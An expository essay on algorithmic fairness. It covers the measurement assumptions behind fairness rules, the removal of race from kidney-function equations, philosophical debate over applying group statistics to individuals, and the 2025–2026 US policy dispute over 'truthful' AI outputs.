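"We're all equal" means that every group has nearly the same distribution of the construct, however much individuals vary within each group. Formally, the *Wasserstein distance* between any two groups' distributions is less than ε, a small number such as 0.01. If each distribution is a mound of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one mound into the other.

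The two assumptions conflict when the measured gap between groups is large. Suppose a college has 800 places and 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. 500 applicants from A and 300 from B pass the entrance exam. If the exam measures ability accurately, the college should admit those 800 people. If the groups are equally able, each has 400 able applicants and the exam created the gap, so the college should admit 400 from each group by raising the pass mark for A and lowering it for B.

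Either policy is a distortion if the assumption behind the other is true. If the exam is accurate, admitting 400 from each group turns away 100 able people in A and admits 100 less able people in B. If the groups are equal, following the exam admits at least 100 less able people in A and turns away at least 100 able people in B. Friedler and colleagues prove that a rule that treats people with similar data alike is guaranteed to be fair to individuals only if the data are accurate. They also prove that a rule that equalises outcomes between groups is guaranteed to avoid discrimination if the groups are equal, but can create it if they aren't.

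Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, therefore describe a range of positions between them, using a number α (the Greek letter alpha) between 0 and 1:

gap between groups in the construct = α × gap between groups in the measure

If α is 0, the groups are equal and none of the measured gap is real, while if α is 1, all of it is real. A program passes the test if the gap in its decisions is no larger than α times the measured gap. In the college example, the measured gap is 20 percentage points (50% against 30%), so an α of 0.5 allows a gap of up to 10 points, such as 450 people from A and 350 from B.

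The consequences of choosing the wrong α depend on the direction of the mistake. If it is too low, errors are unavoidable, because the program's accuracy, averaged over the two groups, can be at most:

1 − ½ × (true α − assumed α) × measured gap

A college that assumes an α of 0 when the true value is 1 can therefore be right about at most 1 − ½ × 1 × 0.2 = 90% of applicants. This matches the example, where 200 of the 2,000 decisions were wrong. If the assumed α is too high, the program can still be accurate, but it can also pass the test while exaggerating the gap between groups, which Yeom and Tschantz call *disparity amplification*.

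Yeom and Tschantz use this idea to assess several popular fairness rules. *Demographic parity* (equal selection rates) suits the assumption that the groups are equal. *Equalised odds*, which requires a program to make each kind of error equally often in every group, suits the assumption that the data are accurate, because it measures errors against the recorded outcomes. *Predictive parity* requires people with the same prediction to have the same recorded outcomes, on average, in every group. It does not protect against amplification under any assumption. Yeom and Tschantz construct a program that satisfies it while deciding almost entirely by group membership.

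A program can also pass Yeom and Tschantz's own test and be badly wrong. If half of each group is qualified, a program that is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other will select half of each, so there is no gap to detect. The result also doesn't depend on which group is ahead. With an α of 0.5, the college could admit 350 people from A and 450 from B and pass. Yeom and Tschantz accept that failing their test is evidence against a program, but passing it doesn't show that the program is sound.

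The main objection is that α can't be determined from the data. An exam gap of 20 points is compatible with any value from 0 to 1, so people can choose the value that supports the policy they already wanted. Yeom and Tschantz would set α through "social research and public dialogue". Research can provide evidence about how much of a gap is real, but dialogue is suited to other questions because it can't change that amount.

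Dialogue is more appropriate for a second meaning of "we're all equal", which Friedler and colleagues also describe. Someone may accept that the groups differ now but think a college should ignore the difference because its cause, such as bad schools, is outside people's control. Friedler and colleagues treat both meanings as a single axiom because the mathematics is the same, but the distinction matters for telling a correction from a distortion. Someone who believes the exam underrates group B is making a factual claim, and if the claim is true, equalising admissions would correct an error. Wanting equal admissions while accepting the scores is a moral position, which gives no reason to change the college's estimate of anybody's ability.

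People can also disagree about α because they want to measure different things. Friedler and colleagues imagine one college that wants students who have already reached a high level and another that wants students with high innate potential, whatever their upbringing. The same exam could be a good measure of achievement and a poor measure of potential, so two people could choose different values of α without disagreeing about any fact.

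The best reply to the objection is that evidence from outside the data can narrow the choice. Friedler and colleagues cite research that some verbal questions in the SAT, an American college entrance exam, work differently for African American students, which gives reason to doubt that the scores measure ability equally well in every group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) cites findings that the racial mix of people arrested for violent crimes is in line with victims' descriptions of offenders and with what people admit to in surveys. For drug crimes, however, black and Hispanic offenders are substantially more likely to be arrested than white people who commit the same offence.

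So α may be close to 1 for violent crime and much lower for drug crime, even for the same groups and the same police. It would be wrong to apply either assumption to all data about people. Victims and survey respondents make mistakes too, but their answers don't depend on an officer's decision to arrest someone.

### Keeping values out of the estimate

In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue that a preference for fairness should change only how people use a prediction, not how they make it. For example, they could set different thresholds for different groups.

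Suppose a college admits applicants who have at least a 60% chance of graduating, and wants to admit more people from a disadvantaged group. It could add 10 points to the predicted chance of everyone in that group, or lower the group's threshold to 50%. Both policies admit the same people. But if the college also uses the predictions to decide who needs a tutor, adding 10 points will make a student with a 55% chance look like one with a 65% chance, and the student may not get help. Lowering the threshold leaves that student's prediction at 55%.

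If a change moves the estimate, comparing the new estimate with a reference figure can show whether the change is a correction or a distortion. A change that moves only the threshold is a policy, and people can argue about it without disputing the facts.

The approach often favours using race or sex in the estimate, as Zink and colleagues did with family histories of cancer. Kleinberg and colleagues found in data on college admissions that including variables such as race can increase both equity and efficiency. A later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives an example from Broward County, Florida, where courts used a risk score called COMPAS that ignored sex. Among people with a score of seven, about 55% of women and about 65% of men reoffended. A woman with a seven was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a five, so a judge who used the same cut-off for everyone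 was stricter with women. Adding sex to the score would correct a factual error and could keep some women out of jail.

A fairness constraint on the program can instead make a policy look like a prediction. Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that courts want to detain defendants whose risk of violent crime is above 25%. In the Broward County data, the best way to give black and white defendants equal false-positive rates is to detain white defendants above about 17% and black defendants above about 31%. (One sentence of the paper reverses these thresholds, but its explanation of who is harmed only makes sense in this order.) Someone might defend those thresholds, just as they might defend a higher threshold for single parents because jailing a parent also harms the children. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that people should make such choices openly.

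Including race in an estimate also has drawbacks. According to the later version of the paper, separate estimates by race could encourage false beliefs about inherent differences, separate estimates by sex could reduce trust in the courts, and the law sometimes forbids both. It also notes that leaving such information out sometimes does less harm than one might expect.

A more serious problem is that an estimate can accurately predict the wrong quantity, as when the hospital algorithm predicted cost instead of illness. Someone applying Kleinberg and colleagues' rule to that algorithm would leave its estimates alone and treat any adjustment as a policy choice, even though switching to a better measure of illness corrects a factual error. The rule is sound only after people have agreed on what to predict and found a label that measures it.

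Corbett-Davies and Goel recognise this, and call biased labels "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". They point out that biased inputs, such as past drug arrests, are easier to handle, because a program given each defendant's race can learn how much weight to give the arrests. As with Zink and colleagues' family histories, this works only if the outcomes in the training data are accurate.

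Fairness constraints don't automatically solve the problem either. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) shows that equalising false-positive rates using biased labels sets at least one group's threshold higher than it would be with accurate labels. The true false-positive rates generally remain unequal.

The separation is also harder to apply to systems that write or draw. An image generator given the prompt "a nurse" has to draw somebody, and there is no later step at which to apply a threshold. Developers may still be able to separate what the model has learned about nurses from the rule for choosing whom to draw. If a model has correctly learned that 90% of nurses are women, its developer could have it draw a woman every time, 90% of the time or half the time. The model can follow any of these rules and still be right about nurses, as long as it answers "90%" when asked what share are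 women.

But people who look at the pictures may take them as evidence, as happened in Guilbeault and colleagues' experiment with image searches. A hundred pictures of nurses show each group at some frequency, whether or not the developer intended that frequency to represent anything. If the developer publishes the rule, viewers can at least allow for it.

### Race in the kidney equation

In 2021, American kidney specialists removed race from the equation that doctors use to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. This is an unusually good test case because researchers can check the estimates against direct measurements. The equation estimates the *glomerular filtration rate* (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Researchers can measure GFR by injecting a substance that the kidneys remove and timing how quickly it disappears. That is too slow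 for routine use, so doctors usually estimate GFR from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when the kidneys fail. The 2009 equation also used age, sex and race, and raised the estimate for black patients by about 16%, as mentioned earlier.

Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, developed a replacement equation using creatinine data on 8,254 people. They compared the old and new equations with measured GFR in a separate group of 4,050 people, 14.3% of whom were black. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute, with a plus sign where the estimate was too high.

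| Creatinine equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009, with the adjustment for black patients deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021, refitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |

Deleting the adjustment overcorrects, nearly doubling the typical error for black patients and reversing its direction. The refitted 2021 creatinine equation spreads the error across both groups. For black patients, the median error is about as large as it was with the 2009 equation, but the estimate is now too low instead of too high. For everyone else the error has grown, so by this measure the 2021 equation made estimates less accurate for most people.

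The new equation compares better with the old one on other measures. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a systematic review, notes that in Inker and colleagues' data the new equation was about as good as the old one at putting patients in the right stage of kidney disease. The direction of an error also matters, because an estimate that is too high can delay treatment, while one that is too low can lead to an unnecessary diagnosis or too small a dose of a drug. The new creatinine equation raised Inker and colleagues' estimate of how many black Americans have chronic kidney disease, and lowered their estimate for other Americans or left it unchanged.

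The clearest improvement came from also measuring cystatin C, a protein that builds up when the kidneys fail, as creatinine does, but whose level depends less on muscle. Inker and colleagues found that an equation with both creatinine and cystatin C, and without race, was more accurate than the new equations that used only one of them. Its error also differed less between black participants and others.

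Hsu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*. In their data, removing race from creatinine equations misclassified patients, and adding measurements of body composition and urinary creatinine didn't fix this. That is evidence against the old theory that the adjustment was needed only because black patients have more muscle, at least as far as those measurements capture muscle. Leaving race out of cystatin C equations caused no such problem. The median error for black participants was 0.33 millilitres per minute, indistinguishable from zero, but only 41% of their estimates were within 10% of measured GFR. For an individual patient, the equation's ordinary error may therefore matter more than whether it includes race.

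Whether the 2021 equation is an improvement also depends on the population. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, reports that Europe's federation of laboratory medicine still supports the 2009 equation, without separate values for black patients. That equation is more accurate for people who aren't black, who make up a larger share of Europe's population. *Evaluation of Race-Neutral Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in an Indian Population* cites preliminary data showing that the 2009 equation significantly overestimated GFR in India. The equation had a term for black Americans but none for Indians, so it was never a general correction for ancestry.

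The case also shows how a belief about groups can be confused with an assumption about a measurement. One reason Inker and colleagues give for their work is that race is a social and not a biological construct. But removing race from a creatinine equation requires assuming that black and other patients of the same age and sex, with the same creatinine level, have the same GFR on average. This is a version of "what you see is what you get". It can be false even if race is entirely social, because people in different social groups may differ in diet or health. The assumption can be checked against measured GFR, and in Hsu and colleagues' data it is wrong for creatinine and roughly right for cystatin C. Assuming "we're all equal" in GFR itself would be no better, since kidney failure is more common among black Americans and an equation that gave both groups the same average GFR would hide that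 difference.

Most of the argument for removing race concerned the effects on patients. In the United States, patients can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated GFR falls to 20, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains. Under the 2009 equation, a black patient with an estimate of 20 had the same blood result as a white patient of the same age and sex with an estimate of about 17 (20 divided by 1.16). The adjustment could therefore delay black patients in joining the list. This delay was a mistake to the extent that the adjustment was too large, but to the extent that it reflected a real difference in GFR, removing it gives black patients waiting time at a higher level of kidney function than others.

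Following Kleinberg and colleagues' rule, doctors could instead use the most accurate equation, and transplant officials who wanted to make up for past disadvantage could set a higher GFR threshold for black patients. This wouldn't affect other uses of the estimate, such as choosing drug doses. But it would put race explicitly into the rules for sharing out donated kidneys, which many people would find harder to accept than a change to an equation. Doctors would also have to keep assigning every patient to a racial category.

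The task force that settled the matter in the United States, set up by the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology, weighed accuracy alongside other criteria. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists all six, including agreement with measured GFR, the availability of blood tests, the consequences for care and how well each approach centred on patients. The task force recommended that all American laboratories immediately adopt the 2021 creatinine equation. That may well have been a reasonable compromise, since not every laboratory could easily measure cystatin C. But it put a judgment about consequences into the estimate itself, so a doctor who sees only the result can't tell how much accuracy the task force gave up, or for whom.

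In June 2022, the national transplant network required race-neutral estimates of kidney function for new patients on the waiting list. Transplant centres also had to give black candidates who were already waiting credit for time they had lost because of the old equation. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed this up at one centre in April 2024. Of 274 eligible black patients, 109 received waiting-time credit, with a median of 1.7 years and a total of 298.5 years.

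These figures show that the change greatly altered some patients' places in the queue, but not how many people got a transplant sooner or lived longer because of it. There are too few donated kidneys for everyone, so moving one patient forward moves another back. Measured GFR can show whose kidneys are failing, but deciding how to share out the organs requires a value judgment.

Another 104 of the 274 patients (38%) did not qualify for the credit because they had no record of an old blood test showing that their GFR would have been low enough under the new equation. People who had rarely seen a doctor before their kidneys failed were probably the least likely to have such a record.

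## Whether a true group statistic justifies a belief about a person

People may be uneasy when someone uses a group statistic to draw a conclusion about a person, even if the statistic is accurate and covers the right population and year. Philosophers have argued since about 2011 over whether drawing such a conclusion is a mistake and, if so, whether it is an error in reasoning or only a moral one.

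### How far a true figure extends

A high proportion of British Dalmatians are infertile. Suppose someone who knows this tells a friend not to bother having her Dalmatian spayed, since it's probably infertile already. The advice is wrong even though the figure is accurate, because most of the infertile dogs are infertile only as a result of being spayed. The example comes from *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines*, Hear This Idea's write-up of an interview with the Cambridge philosopher. Munton calls a statistic *projectable* to a new case if it reliably extends to that case.

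Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, argues that anyone who believes a statistic also has some idea, usually unspoken, of the circumstances in which it would hold. That idea can be wrong even if the statistic is right, and the person will then make mistakes when reasoning about new cases. She thinks this flaw explains much of the worry about statistics on race and sex, though beliefs with no moral significance can have it too.

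Some invented numbers show how this happens with jobs. A country has 1,000 young men and 1,000 young women, and 200 of each have the ability to be engineers. Schools and families encourage the boys more, so 80 of the able men become engineers but only 20 of the able women. Women are therefore 20% of engineers. Someone who knows this figure, but takes it as a measure of who has the ability, will answer some questions correctly and others badly:

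| Question | Answer from someone who reads the share as ability | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| What share of engineers are women? | 20% | 20% |
| What share of the people able to be engineers are women? | 20% | 50% |
| What share of engineers would be women if schools and families encouraged everyone equally? | 20% | 50% |
| If 20% of young men have the ability, how many young women do? | 5% | 20% |

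Labour statistics can check only the first answer, so they wouldn't reveal that anything was wrong.

Other evidence is needed to establish the cause of a real gap. Meyer, Cimpian and Leslie (2015), in *Women are underrepresented in fields where success is believed to require brilliance*, point out that women have reached parity with men at the PhD level in some sciences but remain scarce in some subjects outside science. A general lack of scientific ability would not produce that pattern. They propose that women are scarce in fields where people think success takes raw talent. El-Hout, Garr Schultz and Cheryan (2021) cite a 2007 report by the US National Academies, which found that research on brains, hormones, child development and evolution had revealed no significant biological differences that would explain the gap.

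Some differences between groups would remain in a fairer world. Hear This Idea notes that old people may sprint more slowly partly because nobody expects them to run. They would still be slower if everyone expected them to. Whether a statistic would hold under new conditions depends on what caused it, and always blaming upbringing is as careless as always blaming biology.

Munton's argument works best when someone uses a figure to draw conclusions about circumstances other than those it describes. It applies less when the circumstances are the same. For example, if someone picks a working engineer at random in the invented country, the chance that the engineer is a woman is 20%.

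### A coat check at the Cosmos Club

Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, begins with an example from a CIA manual on why base rates matter. During the Vietnam War, a fighter attacks an American plane, whose pilot identifies the fighter as Cambodian. In tests, he identifies such planes correctly 80% of the time, but 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and the rest are Cambodian. Out of 100 fighters, he would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian ones and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian. The chance that the fighter was Cambodian is therefore 12 in 29, or 41%, though most people put it well above 50%.

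Gendler's second example is a true story. In 1995, the black historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Nearly all the club's attendants were black, but very few of its members were. The woman clearly did something wrong, but she seemed to have followed the advice in the CIA manual.

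People who want to avoid her mistake may decide to ignore such base rates. Gendler describes experiments by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which people accepted that an insurer could charge more in risky neighbourhoods. When they learned that the risk was correlated with the neighbourhoods' racial mix, many of them, especially liberals, rejected using the same information. Gendler counts this as an *epistemic* cost, a loss of knowledge, because they discarded relevant information.

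Gendler thinks remembering the base rates also causes problems, because the associations then come to mind unbidden and suppressing them takes effort. She cites a study in which white students did worse on a test of concentration after talking to a black experimenter than after talking to a white one. Psychologists have since had trouble replicating many studies of this kind of mental fatigue. Gendler concludes that people apparently can't be "both rational and equitable" in a society that race shapes this deeply.

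Others think the dilemma is avoidable. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* (2017) argues that people can know about a stereotype without always being influenced by it, and can arrange their surroundings so that it seldom comes to mind. *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue* warns against trying to forget stereotypes, because someone who didn't know them couldn't recognise when another person was suffering because of one. *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk* questions whether a rational person must match their estimate about each individual to the group's base rate.

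The story is also weaker evidence for the dilemma than it looks. Franklin told the woman that all the attendants were in uniform, and he wasn't. Suppose 55 black people are in the building, 50 of them attendants and 5 of them guests. Based on race alone, there is a 91% chance that a black man there is an attendant. But if only one attendant is out of uniform, a black man in evening clothes is one of six people, five of whom are guests, and the chance falls to 17%. The woman used the base rate and ignored his clothes, which is the reverse of the usual mistake about the fighter plane.

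### Requiring more evidence when a belief could wrong someone

Those 55 people come from Basu, in *Radical Moral Encroachment*, who changes the story so that male staff and guests all wear tuxedos. Clothing now tells the woman nothing and the 91% stands. Most people would believe in rain tomorrow on a 90% forecast, but Basu thinks the woman still shouldn't believe that the man is an attendant. She defends *moral encroachment*, the view that the amount of evidence a belief needs depends partly on what is morally at stake:

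a belief is justified only if P(belief is true | evidence) ≥ t, where t depends on the moral stakes

The idea builds on a more familiar one about practical stakes. If a waiter is "pretty sure" that a dish has no nuts, that is good enough for a diner who merely dislikes them but not for one with a deadly allergy, though both heard the same words.

Basu argues that a belief based on a group statistic can wrong a person even when it is true. She imagines a visitor who privately counts every black man at the club as staff to work out how well staffed it is. She argues that he wrongs even the men who are staff, because he relies on a pattern that racial exclusion created and takes no extra care over it. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, she similarly argues that someone who expects a black diner to tip badly because of his race wrongs the diner, even if the diner does tip badly.

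Basu largely accepts the complaint that her view would have people walking on "epistemic eggshells" around disadvantaged groups. She also thinks that moral stakes can lower the standard of evidence for a belief, for example when a woman reports a sexual assault, and doubts that any general principle could determine when they raise it and when they lower it. This is a serious weakness, because without such a principle people can set the standard wherever it gives the answer they wanted.

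Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, offers something closer to a rule. She distinguishes being confident of a claim from *accepting* it, which means taking it for granted and no longer considering that it might be false. Someone may accept a claim if being certain of it wouldn't change what is best to do. In Basu's version, let b be the benefit to the woman of getting her coat a little sooner and c the moral cost of treating a guest as a servant. If she were certain that the man was staff, she should hand him the ticket. On her actual evidence, she should do so only if:

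(50/55) × b > (5/55) × c, or c < 10 × b

If the insult is more than ten times as bad as a short wait, she should look for someone who is clearly an attendant. In that case, she may remain 91% confident that the man is an attendant, but her evidence doesn't justify taking it for granted.

Bolinger argues that even a single mistake of this kind matters because successful black Americans face it again and again, and the repetition makes it harder for them to be recognised as people with authority. Someone who knowingly adds to that pattern does more wrong than someone whose mistake isn't part of one. In another of Bolinger's examples, Franklin dresses as a waiter for a Halloween party at a club whose staff are all white. A woman who hands him her coat check is just as mistaken, but he chose the uniform and could easily have avoided the confusion, so he has little to complain about.

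Bolinger also allows that strong evidence of a different kind can justify accepting a claim at a lower probability. If one company owns 90% of a town's buses, a court shouldn't hold it liable for an accident on that basis alone, but could do so on the word of a witness who is right 80% of the time.

An opponent could say that all this concerns what the woman should do, and that the 91% was the only belief she needed. Kleinberg and colleagues would similarly keep values out of an estimate and apply them to the decision. Bolinger answers that people can't plan anything while keeping every possibility in mind. They have to take most things for granted, so rules about when to do this are rules of good thinking as well as good conduct.

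### Blaming the handling of the evidence

In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, Gardiner defends the older view that evidence alone determines whether a belief is justified. She argues that ordinary standards of evidence can explain what the woman at the club did wrong, without being adjusted for moral considerations.

She points out that moral encroachment has some strange results. Brown-eyed people are overrepresented in prisons, so a randomly chosen prisoner is even more likely to have brown eyes than a randomly chosen person. But being in prison is a morally loaded fact, so the view might permit believing that the person has brown eyes and forbid believing it of the prisoner, even though the evidence about the prisoner is stronger. In another example, a teacher expects half his class to do better than average but forms no expectation about the other half, which may be kind but isn't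 rational.

Gardiner also objects on political grounds. Part of the injustice of American prisons is that being black makes a particular person more likely to be imprisoned, and people who refuse to apply the statistic to individuals can't describe that injustice properly.

She argues that most of the wrong in real cases comes from overlooking evidence. For example, a consultant visits a firm where almost all the women are administrative assistants, and he concludes that a woman he sees in the corridor is one too. He can probably also see that she is older than the assistants, is wearing a lab coat, or has just left a private office. People tend to give race and sex too much weight compared with such details. They also overestimate how common crime is. In an invented example, 3 in 1,000 people in one group commit robbery, compared with 1 in 1,000 in another. The first group's rate is three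 times as high, but 997 of every 1,000 people in it have robbed nobody, so it would be absurd to suspect a member of the group because of that rate.

The consultant may have nothing else to go on, perhaps because he has seen only a woman's name on a list. Gardiner would let him conclude that she is *probably* an assistant, as long as he drops the idea easily. If 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died, it was probably yellow, but nobody should believe outright that it was. While Gardiner was writing her essay in a café, two young men asked how her homework was going. She thinks their guess was reasonable and did her no wrong, but that they treated her badly afterwards, when she told them it was a book chapter and they questioned her several times before believing her.

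This explains most everyday cases without appealing to moral encroachment. It doesn't fully answer Basu, because in her example the tuxedos mean that the woman has no better evidence to overlook. Gardiner can say that the woman should stop at "probably", but some defenders of moral encroachment think that even this wrongs the man. Both sides accept the 91%, so no further fact about the club would settle their disagreement. In *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, Basu (2021) distinguishes the claim that morality affects whether a belief is justified from the claim that a belief can itself wrong someone. She accepts both, but a reader could accept only the second and conclude that the woman's belief was justified and still wronged the man.

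Weber (2024), in *An argument for moral evidentialism*, thinks that morality itself requires people to base their beliefs on evidence, with a few exceptions. In his example, Dolores is unlikely to live another three months, and he argues that she morally ought to believe this.

### Reasonable beliefs from skewed evidence

So far the evidence has been accurate, but the philosopher Endre Begby argues that people whose evidence is skewed can arrive at a prejudiced belief by reasoning well. According to Basu, Begby thinks that people who grow up in a deeply prejudiced place, with no access to anything that contradicts the prejudice, are victims of their surroundings, and that it would be perverse to blame them for the beliefs that predictably result. On this view, whoever skewed the evidence is at fault.

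Basu's reply draws on her own schooling in Canada. Until she went to university, nobody taught her that the state had taken First Nations, Inuit and Métis children from their families and put them in residential schools to assimilate them. She argues that if we simply excuse everyone with that education, the country goes on neglecting what happened to those children.

The two positions can be combined, because a belief can be reasonable when a person forms it and stop being reasonable once they learn how lopsided their sources were. For example, someone who knows that a city's drug arrests depend on where its police patrol can no longer reasonably treat the arrests as a plain record of who uses drugs.

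### How accurate are stereotypes?

Begby's argument does not establish how often people's beliefs about groups are wrong. The social psychologist Lee Jussim argues that they are right more often than his field has assumed. He has reviewed studies that compare people's estimates with outside measurements such as census figures, and in many of them the correlation is above 0.5, which is high for social psychology. He recognises exceptions, notably beliefs about national character, which often don't match personality test results. He also argues that people rely much less on a stereotype once they know something specific about a person, a more optimistic view than Gardiner's of how people weigh evidence.

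How accurate a set of beliefs looks depends on the measure. Suppose women hold 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the jobs in four occupations, and someone guesses 5%, 35%, 65% and 95%. The guesses correlate perfectly with the true figures, but they exaggerate every difference between occupations by half and are wrong by 10 percentage points on average. Jussim therefore looks at the size of the errors as well as correlations.

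Many stereotypes don't contain a number to check. "The Dutch are tall" is roughly accurate. "The Irish are red-headed" is false of most Irish people, since only about 10% have red hair, though red hair is more common in Ireland than in most countries.

The choice of reference figure matters at least as much. A belief about which groups use illegal drugs could closely match arrest records but be badly wrong about drug use. Someone who knows that women are 20% of engineers would count as accurate in a study of this kind even if he thought this was because women can't do the work. So Jussim's evidence is a good reason to reject the claim that stereotypes are generally false, but it doesn't address Munton's concern.

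### Values inside a prediction

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that designers of machine-learning programs can't avoid making choices like these, and that the choices bring values into the programs. One of her main examples is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The designers can't observe every offence, so they have to choose a proxy such as rearrest. They also have to decide how many false alarms to tolerate to miss fewer reoffenders.

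The second point goes back to Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgments whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so somebody must decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For a program that flags defendants as dangerous, the rule that does least harm on average is to flag someone if:

P(reoffends) > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

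If jailing a harmless person is as bad as releasing a dangerous one, the cut-off for jailing someone is a 50% chance that they are dangerous. If it is three times as bad, the cut-off is 75%. Crime data cannot determine how much worse one error is than the other.

Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, answered Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept hypotheses at all, because they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do with it. That deals with much of the problem of false alarms, but not with the choice of proxy, because even an excellent estimate of the chance of rearrest is not an estimate of the chance of reoffending. Values can determine which question a designer asks, but they can't change the answer to a question such as how many people the police rearrested within two years.

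### Withholding, qualifying or changing a true generalisation

Most of these philosophers would accept a true figure and restrict what people conclude from it. Basu would ask people to withhold the belief about the man at the club. Bolinger would let them keep the 91% figure as long as they keep allowing for the chance that he's a guest. Neither argument justifies misreporting how many of the club's staff are black, and Basu's complaint about exclusion depends on that number.

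Gardiner would qualify the conclusion with "probably" and look for more specific evidence. She adds that a belief's moral character depends on the thoughts and attitudes that accompany it. Two people may both think that some young men in an alley are probably selling drugs, but one may regard them as predators while the other thinks of the poverty that led them there. Gendler holds that withholding a base rate has a drawback even when there are good reasons to do it. Jussim's position doesn't support changing an accurate figure, since people who believed the new one would know less than before. Begby's argument supports fixing the source by supplying the evidence people have been missing, and Johnson's supports stating which proxy and which errors the designers chose.

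Munton (2021) goes further in *Base rate neglect in the service of modal knowledge*, arguing that there can be good reasons to misrepresent a base rate, to do with knowledge and not only with fairness. She discusses how children's books depict minority groups. If a child's books show women as engineers only as often as they really are, she will have a good idea of how things are but may get a poor idea of how they could be. In *Lost in (Modal) Space*, Munton (2023) presents this as a conflict between two kinds of knowledge, because matching beliefs to the evidence helps people learn about the actual world but can stop them from learning what else is possible.

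The argument assumes that people learn what is possible mainly from what they have seen, which some philosophers reject. Also, a child who treats the pictures as a count will come away with the wrong number. The argument works better for stories, which few people read as statistics, than for a direct question about what share of engineers are women. An answer to that question can include both the true figure and an explanation that it doesn't measure what women are able to do.

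## The American dispute over "truthful outputs"

Since July 2025, the Trump administration has used federal power to discourage some kinds of debiasing, arguing that they make AI systems less truthful. Its opponents reply that uncorrected biases can also make a system wrong. Both sides appeal to accuracy, but they often mean accuracy about different quantities.

### From federal purchasing to a state law

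On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It barred federal agencies from buying AI models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", a phrase quoted by the law firm Arnold & Porter in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The order's list of objectionable ideas includes unconscious bias and systemic racism. Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), accept in their joint comments that the government may well be entitled to be this selective about what it buys for itself. Vendors can comply with part of the order by disclosing a model's *system prompt*, the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything.

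On 11 December 2025, the White House budget office issued "Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles", a memorandum on carrying out the order. On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which was aimed at state laws. The new order cited Colorado's AI law as one that could "force AI models to produce false results", because companies would have to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. Trump gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models, wording that implies the unaltered outputs are truthful.

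Colorado's original 2024 law required companies to guard against discrimination by algorithms. Moriarty (2026) notes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that it didn't expressly require them to build in any ideology. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to overturn the law on 9 April 2026. The US Department of Justice joined the case two weeks later and argued that the law itself compelled developers to discriminate, according to *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*, an article in the advertising trade publication PPC Land. A federal court then temporarily blocked the state from enforcing the law.

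Colorado repealed the law and enacted a replacement on 14 May 2026. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. Public Knowledge and its co-signers describe the new law as covering automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. It excludes AI systems not intended for such uses. Developers must supply documentation, and companies that use the tools must notify the people affected. The law also determines how fault is divided between developers and users when someone sues over discrimination that state law already forbids.

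### The FTC's argument

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) came out on 1 July, almost four months late. The commissioners approved it 2–0 as a proposal and took comments until 31 July. In mid-September the newspaper Mint still described it as a proposal, and there is no sign that the FTC has since adopted, changed or withdrawn it. A policy statement sets out how an agency intends to apply existing law, without creating new duties. This one concerns Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices.

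The argument has five steps:

1. AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect a system to aim for accuracy and to pursue the objectives they give it.
3. A company that secretly steers its system toward some other objective defeats that expectation.
4. This is likely to be deceptive whatever the company's motive, even if it is trying to obey a state law.
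5. A state law that requires a company to deceive its customers conflicts with Section 5, so federal law overrides it.

The FTC's main example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions, "to correct what the developer believes are 'historical injustices' in the facts". The FTC also applies the argument to Colorado, which it says "materially revised" its law. It says the new version still "poses many of the same concerns", because developers could still be liable for discriminatory results when customers use their products.

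Under this theory, *hallucinations*, the fabricated statements in a language model's output, are not deceptive in themselves. The FTC attributes them to the limits of the technology rather than to a decision to pursue a hidden objective. A company could still deceive people about how often they occur.

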